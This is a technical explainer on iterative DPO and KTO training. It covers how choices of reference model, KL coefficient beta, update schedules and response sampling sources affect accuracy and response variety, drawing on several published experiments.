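The reference model and the KL coefficient $\beta$ control how far training moves the policy. In the ideal case they are interchangeable, since three rounds with an updated reference at $\beta=0.3$ give the same policy as one round at $\beta=0.1$. In experiments, however, updating the reference has raised scores where lowering $\beta$ did not, and it affects DPO and KTO differently.

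### Four ways to set the reference

Developers can keep the initial model as the reference, replace it after every round or every few training steps, or gradually blend the policy's weights into it. The column on variety lists theoretical predictions because few experiments have measured variety.

| Reference | What holds the policy back | Cost in variety | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model throughout | The initial model, in every round | Lowest | Often the smallest |
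| Last round's policy | That policy, for one round at a time | Grows with each round | Larger, while rounds still supply useful contrast |
| Policy from a few steps ago | Mostly the learning rate and the length of training | Depends on total training | Large when the samples are fresh too |
| Gradual blend | A running average of past policies | Close to frequent replacement unless the blend is slow | Large for DPO, uneven for KTO |

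Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, call the gradual blend a soft update and a full replacement a hard update. In a soft update, they change the reference's weights after every training step:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. With $\alpha=0$ the reference never changes, and with $\alpha=1$ it is always a copy of the policy. For values in between, the reference is an average of past policies with a mean age of $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ steps. At $\alpha=0.6$, a value they often use, the mean age is less than one step, and the initial model's share of the reference falls to about 0.01% after ten steps. A mean age of 100 steps would need an $\alpha$ of about 0.01. The partial updates that Chen and colleagues analysed behave differently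 because they mix the initial model back in every round, so they keep pulling towards it.

Developers also choose where each round starts training, separately from the reference. They can keep the initial model as the reference and still continue training from the latest policy. They can also restart every round from the initial model and train it on the latest policy's responses. Errors from earlier rounds then carry over only through the sampled data, so they have less chance to build up. However, the model must relearn the earlier rounds' improvements each time.

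### Three rounds of mathematics

Xiong and colleagues tested both settings in 2024 with three rounds of DPO on Gemma-1.1-it-7B. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

| Reference | $\beta$ | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model before DPO) | – | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Initial model throughout | 0.1 | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| Updated every round | 0.01 | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| Updated every round | 0.1 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
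| Updated every round | 0.5 | 82.8 | 49.7 |

The choice of reference mattered most. At $\beta=0.1$, the run with a fixed reference gained little more than a third as much as the run with an updated reference. If we treat the scores as independent, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 1.5 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH, so gaps of 4.0 and 3.2 points are unlikely to come from the choice of test problems.

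The ranking of the three $\beta$ values is much less certain. The best value leads the others by at most 2.2 points on GSM8K and 1.5 on MATH, which is about one and a half standard errors. The worst value is 0.01 on one test and 0.5 on the other. Each row also appears to come from a single training run, so chance differences between runs add uncertainty.

The score with a fixed reference is oddly low. Both runs use the initial model as the reference in the first round, and after that round the run with an updated reference had already reached 81.5% and 49.1%. The fixed run finished below both figures after three rounds. If a fixed reference only limited further progress, accuracy should have stayed level after the first round. The difference may be due to chance, or the later rounds may have lowered accuracy.

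Treating more rounds as equivalent to a lower $\beta$ also fails to predict these results. In the ideal case, three rounds with an updated reference at $\beta=0.5$ match a fixed reference at 0.17, which keeps the model closer to its original reference than the fixed run's 0.1 does. Yet the updated run scored 2.9 points higher on GSM8K and 1.7 higher on MATH. One reason is that DPO has no finite optimum when right answers always beat wrong ones, so how far the model moves in a round depends on the learning rate and the length of the round as well as on $\beta$. A run with a fixed reference at about 0.03 would have tested whether updating the reference does anything that a lower $\beta$ cannot, but Xiong and colleagues report a fixed reference only at 0.1.

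They say updating the reference model helps because the objective no longer penalises the policy's total distance from the initial model. An answer check in mathematics is more accurate than a reward model for chat, so optimising for it without the penalty is less risky. They also suspect that variety matters less in mathematics because correct solutions make up only a small part of the possible responses.

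That second suggestion is hard to reconcile with their explanation that lost diversity caused the weak result at $\beta=0.01$. Both could be true if narrowing is harmful only beyond some point, but without a measure of diversity, their results can't show where that point is.

Xiong and colleagues also describe the choice as a trade-off between performance on the training task and the model's other abilities, because keeping the model close to its initial version is known to reduce forgetting. Both of their benchmarks resemble the training problems, so their tests do not show whether other abilities are lost.

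### Why the lowest β leads at first

In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, $\beta=0.01$ gave the largest gain in GSM8K accuracy in the first round, but diminishing gains in the next two. Each round improved the policy less at 0.5 than at 0.1. The first-round result agrees with Tunstall and colleagues (2023), who also found 0.01 best for offline chat training. Offline training has no later rounds, so a setting's effect on them doesn't matter there.

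The early lead comes from how DPO weights each pair. The weight falls as the log-ratios of the winner and the loser move apart, and it falls more slowly when $\beta$ is low.

| Difference in log-ratios | Weight at $\beta=0.01$ | Weight at $\beta=0.1$ | Weight at $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.00005 |
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.007 | practically 0 |

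At $\beta=0.5$, a pair has almost no effect on the gradient once the chosen response's policy-to-reference log-ratio exceeds the rejected response's by more than 10. At $\beta=0.01$, the pair keeps close to its full weight for the whole round, so the policy moves further from the reference and the first round yields a larger gain.

But the gradient also contains $\beta$ as a factor, so when training begins it is 50 times smaller at 0.01 than at 0.5. Whether this slows training depends on the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice, divides each parameter's average gradient by its typical size plus a small constant, epsilon. If epsilon is tiny compared with the gradient, the gradient's scale cancels out and $\beta$ hardly affects the size of the first steps. If epsilon is comparatively large, a smaller $\beta$ also means smaller steps. The best $\beta$ in one paper may therefore not carry over to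 a run with different optimiser settings.

The further a round moves the policy towards correct answers, the less likely the next round is to sample the wrong answers it needs for preference pairs. Suppose the policy answers a problem correctly 70% of the time, and a round raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 1, 2 or 4, depending on $\beta$. Accuracy on that problem rises to 86%, 95% or 99%, and the chance that 30 samples in the next round include at least one wrong answer is 99%, 82% or 21%, respectively.

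Xiong and colleagues give a similar but more cautious explanation. They write that policies trained with a very low $\beta$ tend to lose diversity quickly, which may limit the variety of trajectories collected for later rounds. Since most prompts in their main run still yielded training examples, the harm probably came more from pairs with fewer distinct mistakes and solutions than from a shortage of pairs.

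Other explanations are possible. A policy that gains more in the first round has less left to gain, although this alone would not make it finish behind. The larger move away from the reference model at a low $\beta$ could also have lowered the probability of correct responses through likelihood displacement. The learning rate, tuned in the first round, may not suit later rounds at every $\beta$.

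### Updating the reference on fixed data

Developers usually collect new responses when they update the reference between rounds, which makes the effects of the two changes hard to separate. Gorbatovski and colleagues instead updated the reference while training on a fixed set of preferences. They call their methods trust-region DPO and trust-region KTO, after older algorithms that limit each update to a region around the current solution.

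They wanted to address overoptimisation, in which a policy gets worse as it moves further from the reference. They point out that as the loss on a pair falls, its gradient and curvature vanish. If the probabilities of both the winner and the loser have started to fall by then, as in likelihood displacement, the decline may be hard to reverse. Replacing the reference restores the gradient and the curvature.

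They illustrated this with a tiny recurrent network that chose among nine sequences of actions. They fine-tuned it on three of the sequences, then trained it on a single preference pair, and repeated this with 100 random seeds. Ordinary DPO moved some probability to sequences outside the pair. With either kind of update, those sequences lost probability and the preferred sequence gained probability. Ordinary KTO didn't have this problem, so there was nothing for an update to correct.

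They then trained two versions of Llama-3-8B for chat. One was the base model, which they fine-tuned themselves, and the other was Meta's instruction-tuned model. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares responses with those of a baseline model. The figures are from the ICLR 2025 version of the paper.

| Starting model | Loss | Fixed reference | Soft update, $\alpha=0.8$ | Hard update every 32 steps |
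|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| Base | IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| Base | KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
| Instruct | DPO | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Instruct | IPO | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| Instruct | KTO | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

Hard updates added 9.5 points for DPO and 2.3 for KTO when training started from the base model, and 2.5 points for DPO and 8.2 for KTO when it started from the instruct model. The fixed-reference scores come from another team's runs with the same set-up, so implementation differences may account for part of any gain.

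Much of KTO's small gain from the base model comes from updating too often. When Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the interval, the two losses needed different values:

| Steps between hard updates | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.4 | 27.7 | 24.3 | 21.7 | 20.3 |
| KTO | 11.8 | 16.5 | 20.3 | 20.2 | 20.7 |

KTO gains 6.5 points at its best interval. The dataset has about 61,000 pairs and the batch size is 128, so one pass takes about 480 steps. At an interval of 256, the reference changes only once in the run.

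KTO's loss may explain this. Its gradient shrinks for responses that have moved far from the reference, and frequent reference updates remove this protection. These updates would harm DPO less because it never reduces the weight on badly ranked pairs. The paper does not test this explanation.

KTO was also more fragile on Pythia-2.8B, an older and smaller model. With hard updates every 64 steps, a judge preferred the updated KTO model in 2.6% of comparisons and ordinary KTO in 88.0%. The updated model won by 40.4% to 33.6% with updates every 512 steps, but lost by 11.8% to 79.2% with updates every 1,024 steps. DPO's results changed far less with the interval, but updating did not help DPO at every model size. With soft updates at $\alpha=0.6$ on a dialogue task, the updated DPO model won by 42.4% to 32.4% at 2.8 billion parameters and lost by 35.0% to 40.6% at 6.9 billion.

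Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured variety with Self-BLEU, a score for how much a model's responses overlap in wording. Responses tended to become less varied as policies moved further from the initial model, whether or not the reference was updated. At the same level of variety, a judge model gave higher ratings to policies trained with an updated reference, and their peak score was also higher. Lowering $\beta$ with a fixed reference did not produce these gains. The ratings cover only 150 deliberately provocative prompts, but like the mathematics runs, they suggest that updating the reference does more than weaken the pull towards it.

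Updating the reference model added only 3% to 7% to training time. An updated reference model must stay in memory, whereas developers can unload a fixed one after computing its probabilities once.

### Refreshing the samples and the reference together

Lanchantin and colleagues compared different intervals between refreshes of the generating model. They call training online when the interval $s$ is 1 step and semi-online when it is longer. For mathematics, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition problems from NuminaMath, using DPO with $\beta=0.1$. For chat, they used 1,000 prompts from real conversations, scores from a reward model, and $\beta=0.01$.

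The first three columns give percentage accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, including AMC23, a small set of competition problems. The last two give scores on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4, and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts judged by GPT-4o. Separate models produced the mathematics and chat scores.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
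| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The standard errors on Math500 are a little over one point, too large to distinguish the semi-online and online runs from each other or from GRPO. Refreshing only every 100 steps made chat training unstable, perhaps because the 1,000 prompts last only about 32 steps, so the policy went through the same responses three times before each refresh.

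The semi-online and online mathematics runs updated the reference model together with the generator, while all the chat runs kept the initial model as the reference. Both choices produced large gains, but on different tasks and with different values of $\beta$.

If the reference changes at every step, it is identical to the policy whenever the loss is computed. Both implicit rewards are then zero, every pair has a weight of one half, and the DPO gradient reduces to

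$$-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big]$$

In this case, $\beta$ scales the gradient but no longer pulls the policy towards anything. The learning rate, optimiser and training length determine how far the policy moves.

Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO diverge suddenly and found that a larger epsilon in Adam made this less common. They used an epsilon of $10^{-4}$ for mathematics and $10^{-8}$ for chat. Xiong and colleagues saw the model's reasoning collapse within a few steps at the same learning rate, $10^{-6}$. The larger epsilon shrinks the updates, which may be part of the reason this rate worked for Lanchantin and colleagues.

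Several changes to the loss made no clear difference in the mathematics runs. Pairing every correct response with every incorrect one performed about as well as drawing a single random pair, and so did adding the GRPO loss. Adding a term that directly raises the winner's probability did not help, which the paper attributes to winners not losing much probability without it. For GRPO, increasing the group size from 4 responses to 8 raised Math500 accuracy from 55.7% to 58.1%, and 12 responses gave 57.6%.

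They also tested each model on the other task, which gives some evidence on forgetting. GPT-4o judged the responses on both chat benchmarks here, so the AlpacaEval 2 scores are not comparable with those above.

| Online DPO on | Reference | $\beta$ | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither task | – | – | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics | Updated | 0.1 | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
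| Chat | Fixed | 0.01 | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | Updated | 0.1 | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | Fixed | 0.01 | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | Fixed | 0.01 | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat lowered Math500 accuracy by 12.4 points even with a fixed reference, because the KL pull towards the initial model at $\beta=0.01$ was too weak to preserve its mathematical ability. Training on chat and mathematics together, with the same $\beta$ and a fixed reference, raised accuracy to 57.3%. Including mathematics in the training data therefore protected accuracy far better than the KL pull did. Training on mathematics with an updated reference did not reduce the chat scores, although both chat benchmarks contain some mathematics and code.

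### Whether updating causes collapse

When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the initial model as the reference in online DPO on mathematics, responses collapsed to excessively short lengths, and the validation reward fell along with length. When they updated the reference, responses gradually became longer. Faster training also raised the risk of collapse.

They trace this mainly to the starting model, whose responses were either very short or very long. The short ones were more often correct at the start, so choosing short responses was an easy way to gain reward. They don't explain why updating the reference helped. It may have helped because updating at every step gives all pairs equal weight. With a fixed reference, the weights range from 0 to 1, and a few pairs that the policy ranks badly can dominate a batch.

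This is a collapse in length and accuracy, so it does not show that updating the reference preserves variety. Token entropy fell sharply in the semi-online and online DPO runs, which updated the reference, and in the GRPO run, which did not. It also fell in online DPO with a fixed reference on mathematics, where a collapse was more likely than on chat. Entropy can therefore collapse without updating. It remains unclear whether updating speeds up the fall without a comparison of entropy in otherwise identical runs.

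Offline DPO appears to be the exception because its measured entropy did not fall. But this entropy was measured on the training responses, which the initial model had written, so the policy's own responses could still have become less varied.

Lanchantin and colleagues also tried to keep entropy from falling by adding a reward for it to the loss, with coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.0005. No coefficient they tried kept entropy stable throughout training, and they left the problem to future work.

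The amount of training between reference updates helps reconcile these results with the theory. If every update followed a full ideal round, 1,000 updates would be equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by 1,000, and almost none of the original variety would survive among responses with unequal rewards. But when the reference changes at every step, the policy moves only one step between updates. Splitting a 1,000-step run into 1,000 intervals instead of three doesn't add any steps. Variety depends on how far the policy moves in total, which the number of updates predicts poorly.

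The amount of training between refreshes was similar in the two sets of mathematics experiments. At $s=100$, the policy sees 6,400 prompts between refreshes and can form pairs from about half of them. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, the best checkpoints in a round came after roughly 4,800 to 19,200 pairs. The more frequent schedules differ mainly in using newer samples. When the policy begins to favour one solution, a frequent refresh soon adds its new mistakes to the training data, whereas a policy trained in long rounds keeps learning from the mistakes of an earlier version.

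The task matters too. Entropy fell less on chat than on mathematics, even though chat had the lower $\beta$. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that one reason may be the reward model's graded scores, which allow gradual improvement. They did not vary the task and the training settings independently, so the effect of the reward remains uncertain.

### Merging earlier policies

Replacing the reference can also pass on errors from noisy labels. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) proposes using a weighted average of all the policies so far, including the initial one, as the reference for the next round. It freezes the policies and learns only the averaging weights, favouring combinations that give preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones. It also adds a bonus, with coefficient $\lambda$, for spreading the weights over several policies.

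In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B was trained with $\beta=0.1$ for three rounds on conversations about helpfulness. A reward model labelled the responses, and 10% of the labels were then swapped at random. Ordinary iterative DPO with an updated reference improved until the second round and got worse in the third.

Of the three values of $\lambda$, 0.1 gave the best result, with the final model beating the fine-tuned model in 68.4% of comparisons. The win rate was 63.0% at $\lambda=0$, where nearly all the weight went to one policy, and 64.8% at $\lambda=0.5$, where the weights were almost equal. Averaging helped much less on prompts from a different dataset, where the win rates were 57.1%, 58.7% and 57.3% for $\lambda=0$, 0.1 and 0.5.

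Fu and Xue attribute the decline of ordinary iterative DPO to accumulated label noise. Xiong and colleagues used checked answers and saw accuracy rise through all three rounds, which is consistent with this explanation, although the models and tasks also differ. Fu and Xue did not measure variety, but merging should slow its loss because it retains some influence from the initial model. The policy can still drift if the learned weights favour recent rounds.

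### How to choose

For DPO on mathematics with reliable answer checks, the best-supported starting point is to update the reference model every round with $\beta=0.1$. The evidence for updating is stronger than the evidence for that exact value of $\beta$. Developers who can do a second run learn more by comparing 0.1 with 0.03 or 0.3 on their own problems than by relying on small differences measured on a 2024 model.

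The right $\beta$ also depends on how many rounds will follow. A low value suits a single round or the last of several, because no later round will draw contrasting answers from the resulting policy. In earlier rounds, a higher value reduces immediate accuracy somewhat but keeps wrong answers and alternative solutions available. The round-by-round results therefore suggest lowering $\beta$ in the final round, though Xiong and colleagues did not test this schedule.

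If accuracy stalls while the usable share of prompts remains high, the policy may still have room to change, so a lower $\beta$ or an updated reference is worth trying. If the usable share or the variety of correct solutions falls quickly, a higher $\beta$ or a shorter round is safer. When the policy already solves nearly every prompt, changing these settings will not restore the missing wrong answers, so harder prompts are a better remedy.

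KTO needs less frequent reference model updates than DPO. On fixed data, it did best with at least 64 steps between updates and sometimes failed badly with fewer. Replacing the reference once per round is a reasonable default, and Xiong and colleagues used this schedule successfully with KTO on all four of their models.

When labels come from a reward model or contain many errors, developers have more reason to keep the initial model in the reference, alone or as part of a merged model. They should compare this with simply updating the reference, which also helped on noisy chat preferences in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments. If other abilities matter, developers should include those tasks in the training data and test them after each round. A fixed reference gives little protection when the KL coefficient is low.

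When developers update the reference model every few steps, $\beta$ is no longer the main control on how far the policy moves. They then have to limit that movement through the learning rate, Adam's epsilon and the stopping point. They should also watch response length and entropy throughout the run. A sudden fall in length is a reason to stop and inspect the responses, even if the reward is still rising.

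## Choosing which models generate the responses

The responses in each round can come from the current policy alone, from the current policy and an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), or from older data. Samples from the current policy show which mistakes it makes now. Older sources can add mistakes and solutions it no longer produces, but they also make it train on text it would rarely write itself.

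### What on-policy sampling protects

DPO works best when the current policy could plausibly have generated both responses. Xiong and colleagues argue that on-policy sampling gives the preferred and rejected responses fairly high probabilities at the start of a round, so both parts of the gradient remain effective. If the rejected response is already unlikely, lowering its probability further mostly shifts probability to whatever was already most likely, which is known as the squeezing effect.

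Responses from the previous round's policy often come close to this ideal. Suppose one round lowered the log-probability of a wrong 300-token solution by 6. If the drop is spread evenly, each token is only 2% less likely than before, and the solution is still nearly on-policy. If the drop is concentrated in the two tokens where the reasoning goes wrong, each is now about 20 times less likely, and DPO further lowers the probability of a step that the policy has mostly stopped generating. Responses from an unrelated model can contain many tokens that are improbable under the current policy.

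On-policy sampling also keeps the comparison fair. When one model writes both responses, features unrelated to correctness appear about equally often in the preferred and rejected responses, so they cancel out on average.

### What it cannot restore

A policy cannot learn from solutions that it no longer samples. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out what one small gradient step does to a single response $y$. Apart from a factor for how sensitive the response's probability is to the parameters, its implicit reward changes in proportion to

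$$p(x,y)\,\big[P_w(y|x)-P_{w,\theta}(y|x)\big]$$

$p(x,y)$ is how often the prompt and response appear together in the data. $P_w$ is the probability that $y$ beats the responses it is paired with there, and $P_{w,\theta}$ is the probability of the same event under the policy's implicit rewards. At the start of a round with an updated reference, $P_{w,\theta}$ is one half for every response. When answers are checked for correctness, the bracketed term is therefore the same for every correct response, and only $p(x,y)$ differs. A correct response that makes up 1% of the data is pushed up one fiftieth as strongly as one that makes up 50%, and a correct response that never appears is not pushed up at all.

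Kim and colleagues also prove that if a policy has the lowest possible DPO loss, changing how it divides probability among responses outside the data does not change the loss. So the loss is the same whether the policy keeps or drops a method that was never sampled.

In their formula, the probability of an unsampled response does not change, which is too simple for a language model. In their test with a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the winner also became more likely. After one step on a whole dataset, many winners became less likely, which they attribute partly to updates on one response changing the probability of others.

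Sampling from an earlier checkpoint can bring back some responses that the policy has stopped producing. Suppose a correct method has fallen from 5% of responses to 0.5% in one round. The method then has only a 14% chance of appearing at least once in 30 samples from the current policy. Taking 10 of the 30 from the previous round's policy raises this to 46%. But the mixture mainly delays the loss, because it can't bring back a method that both models have lost. In Chen and colleagues' theory, even a permanent static source of samples does not stop concentration in the long run when preferences are ranked and the reference is fully updated.

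A toy model from Kim and colleagues makes a similar point. Responses are numbers, the reward falls with the squared distance from one correct number, and the reference is updated every round. They assume that the data cover every possible response, and prove that the policy converges on the correct number. Its variance after $t$ rounds is

$$\sigma_t^2=\frac{\beta\,\sigma_0^2}{\beta+2t\,\sigma_0^2}$$

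At $\beta=0.1$, the variance falls from 1 to 0.048 after one round and to 0.016 after three. Covering every response does not preserve variety when the reward favours a single one.

### Twenty new responses and ten old ones

In 2024, Xiong and colleagues compared mixture sampling with on-policy sampling over three rounds of DPO on Gemma-1.1-it-7B. Both runs used 30 responses per prompt. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

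| Source of the 30 responses | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model before DPO) | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| 30 from the current policy | 83.1 | 49.5 |
| 20 from the current policy, 10 from the previous round's | 83.9 | 51.2 |

In the first round, the older model in the mixture was saved after one epoch (one pass through the data) of fine-tuning. It was weaker than the three-epoch model, scoring 75.1% on GSM8K and 41.1% on MATH. It had also been trained less on the same solutions, so its mistakes may have been more varied. In later rounds, the older model was the one from which the previous round's training had started.

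In the third round, MATH accuracy stopped rising with on-policy sampling but rose from 49.7% to 51.2% with the mixture. Most of the gap between the runs opened in that round, and the on-policy run finished with about the same accuracy as the mixture run had after two rounds. Xiong and colleagues conclude that varied data matter for iterative training. The timing is consistent with this, since a loss of variety should do more harm in later rounds, but they give no measure of diversity for either run.

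The result is suggestive for MATH and weak for GSM8K. The GSM8K gap is 0.8 points, well within the standard error of about 1.5 points for a difference between two independent runs. The MATH gap is 1.7 points, or 1.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time.

Comparing the two models problem by problem could make the MATH result more convincing. If exactly one model were right on 20% of the 5,000 problems, the standard error would fall to about 0.6 points. But the standard error accounts only for the choice of test problems. A second training run with a different random seed might also score differently, and the main text mentions no repeated runs.

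The mixture also changed the number of wrong responses, the variety of solutions and the mix of models within each pair, and no control run separated these effects. If the gain is real, it more likely comes from what the pairs contain than from having more usable pairs, because Xiong and colleagues got the same MATH accuracy with only 12 mixture samples per prompt.

Their theory only loosely supports using an older checkpoint as the second policy. They prove that training improves efficiently when the second policy explores the responses whose rewards are most uncertain, given the data so far. An older checkpoint is a convenient substitute for that policy, but it isn't guaranteed to explore those responses. The proof also assumes a fixed reference model, whereas in the experiment they updated the reference model every round.

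### Where an older model adds contrast

An older model helps most on prompts that the current policy nearly always solves. The table applies the usable-pair formula to different ways of dividing 30 samples.

| Right answers, current / old model | 30 current | 20 current, 10 old | 15 current, 15 old | 30 old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% / 90% | 60% | 81% | 87% | 96% |
| 99% / 98% | 26% | 33% | 36% | 45% |
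| 76% / 62% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3% / 1% | 60% | 51% | 46% | 26% |

In the first row, the mixture raises the share of prompts with a usable pair from 60% to 81%. On-policy sampling would need about 55 responses per prompt to match that. The gain is much smaller when the old model is almost as accurate as the new one, and it disappears on prompts of medium difficulty. On very hard prompts the mixture lowers the share, because the old model is even less likely than the new one to find a right answer.

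A fixed split is therefore wasteful. Developers could first draw 20 responses from the current policy and use the results to choose the source of the last 10. The old model is more likely to supply a mistake if all 20 are right, while the current policy is more likely to supply a solution if all 20 are wrong. With the same number of samples, this rule would give a usable pair on 81% of the prompts in the first row and 60% of those in the last. Xiong and colleagues used the same split for every prompt.

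Mixing responses from the two models makes the pairs partly contrast model versions instead of right and wrong reasoning. In the first row, 20 responses from the current policy contain 0.6 wrong ones on average, and 10 from the old model contain 1.0. The old model therefore produces about 62% of the wrong responses but only 32% of the right ones. If developers draw the winner and loser at random, about 43% of pairs have a right response from the current policy and a wrong one from the old model, and only 12% have the reverse.

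Suppose the new model starts 50% of its solutions by listing the known quantities, the old model does so in 20%, and the habit has no effect on correctness. The habit then appears in 40% of winners and 31% of losers, so DPO makes it more common. Mixing the two models' responses can therefore push the policy further in whatever direction the last round moved it. This may help if those changes were improvements, but it also reinforces accidental changes.

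This can even work against the method that had fallen from 5% to 0.5%. If each model uses it at the same rate in right and wrong responses, the mixture brings it back into the data for these easy prompts, but in about 1.9% of winners compared with 3.3% of losers.

Pairing right and wrong responses from the same model would remove this bias. It would barely reduce coverage, because a model that is right 90% of the time nearly always has a right response to pair with a wrong one. Xiong and colleagues instead drew each winner and loser at random from the pooled responses, so we can't tell from their ablation how much of the gain, if any, came from contrasting model versions.

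### Mixtures tested with repeated runs

Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, tested mixtures on chat. They trained for three rounds on two sets of prompts, Safe-RLHF and Iterative-Prompt, with two responses to each prompt. The same reward model labelled the pairs and judged the final models. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons that each model won against the reference model, with the mean and spread over three seeds.

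| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF, round 2 | Safe-RLHF, round 3 | Iterative-Prompt, round 2 | Iterative-Prompt, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model | 70.4 ± 0.9 | 73.3 ± 0.5 | 71.2 ± 0.9 | 79.0 ± 0.9 |
| Both from the current policy | 71.0 ± 0.3 | 78.3 ± 0.2 | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 83.5 ± 0.9 |
| One from each | 70.2 ± 0.4 | 78.7 ± 0.2 | 80.3 ± 0.7 | 82.1 ± 1.3 |
| Their blended sampler | 71.9 ± 0.7 | 80.7 ± 0.8 | 77.7 ± 0.4 | 84.4 ± 1.7 |

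Taking one response from each model did not clearly beat on-policy sampling. By the third round it was 0.4 points ahead on one set of prompts and 1.4 behind on the other. On Iterative-Prompt, it led in the second round and then fell behind, the opposite of what Xiong and colleagues saw on MATH. Its final average reward on Iterative-Prompt was also lower, at 2.49 against 3.13 for on-policy sampling.

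The set-ups differ enough that both results could be right. Shi and colleagues took half of all responses from the older model, compared with a third in the maths runs. They also used graded rewards, so a pair of good responses could still provide contrast. Once a policy stops making mistakes on a maths problem, its own responses no longer provide that contrast.

Their blended sampler comes from an analysis of how fast DPO converges. If every pair of responses is equally likely to enter the data, the error in the implicit rewards shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step, to at most $0.588^T$ after $T$ steps. Adding pairs in which one response is drawn from those the policy has made more likely relative to the reference, and the other from those it has made less likely, lowers the bound to $0.611^{2^T-1}$. After five steps, the two bounds are about 0.07 and 0.0000002.

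The reason for the speed-up is that DPO's gradient responds too weakly to pairs with very different rewards, because the sigmoid function is flatter there. Sampling those pairs more often corrects for this. In practice, Shi and colleagues combined ordinary on-policy pairs with pairs from two blended models:

$$\pi_1\propto\pi_\theta^{3/2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-1/2},\qquad \pi_2\propto\pi_\theta^{1/2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/2}$$

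The model $\pi_1$ exaggerates the changes that training has made so far, and $\pi_2$ lies halfway between the policy and the reference. Both can be approximated by combining the policy's and the reference's token scores during generation. Using both deliberately contrasts an exaggerated new version with a partly older one, which the maths mixture does by accident.

The blended sampler clearly beat on-policy sampling on Safe-RLHF, by 2.4 points, but its 0.9-point lead on Iterative-Prompt is within the variation between seeds. The same reward model supplied the labels and the final scores, so these gains might not hold under another judge. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test on public benchmarks.

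The convergence proof does not apply well to checked maths answers. It assumes that the better response sometimes loses, so that the implicit rewards have a finite target. It is also about the speed of convergence, not the variety of responses. Its main results assume exact gradients over every possible response, so no response can drop out of the data by chance.

### When other models' responses work better

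On-policy sampling can also fail because the policy's own responses are too poor. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM Alignment?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five models on chat with two rounds of DPO. In each round they used either fresh responses from the policy or stored UltraFeedback responses written by other models. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

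| Data in round 1, then round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Stored | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Fresh | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Stored, stored | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Stored, fresh | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Fresh, stored | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
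| Fresh, fresh | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Llama-3, the strongest model at the start, always gained more from fresh responses. The three weakest models always did better with stored responses, although many of those differences were only a point or two. Zephyr did best with stored responses first and fresh responses second, reaching 33.3%, compared with 19.2% for two rounds of fresh responses.

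Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. A weak policy rarely produces good responses, so it first needs varied examples from elsewhere. Once it can produce good responses itself, the quality of the data matters more.

They tested this on Zephyr with a third set of responses, written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than the UltraFeedback responses but less varied. In the first round, training on this set raised the win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, however, Llama-3's responses added 8.6 points, while more UltraFeedback data added 3.0 and fresh responses added 12.5.

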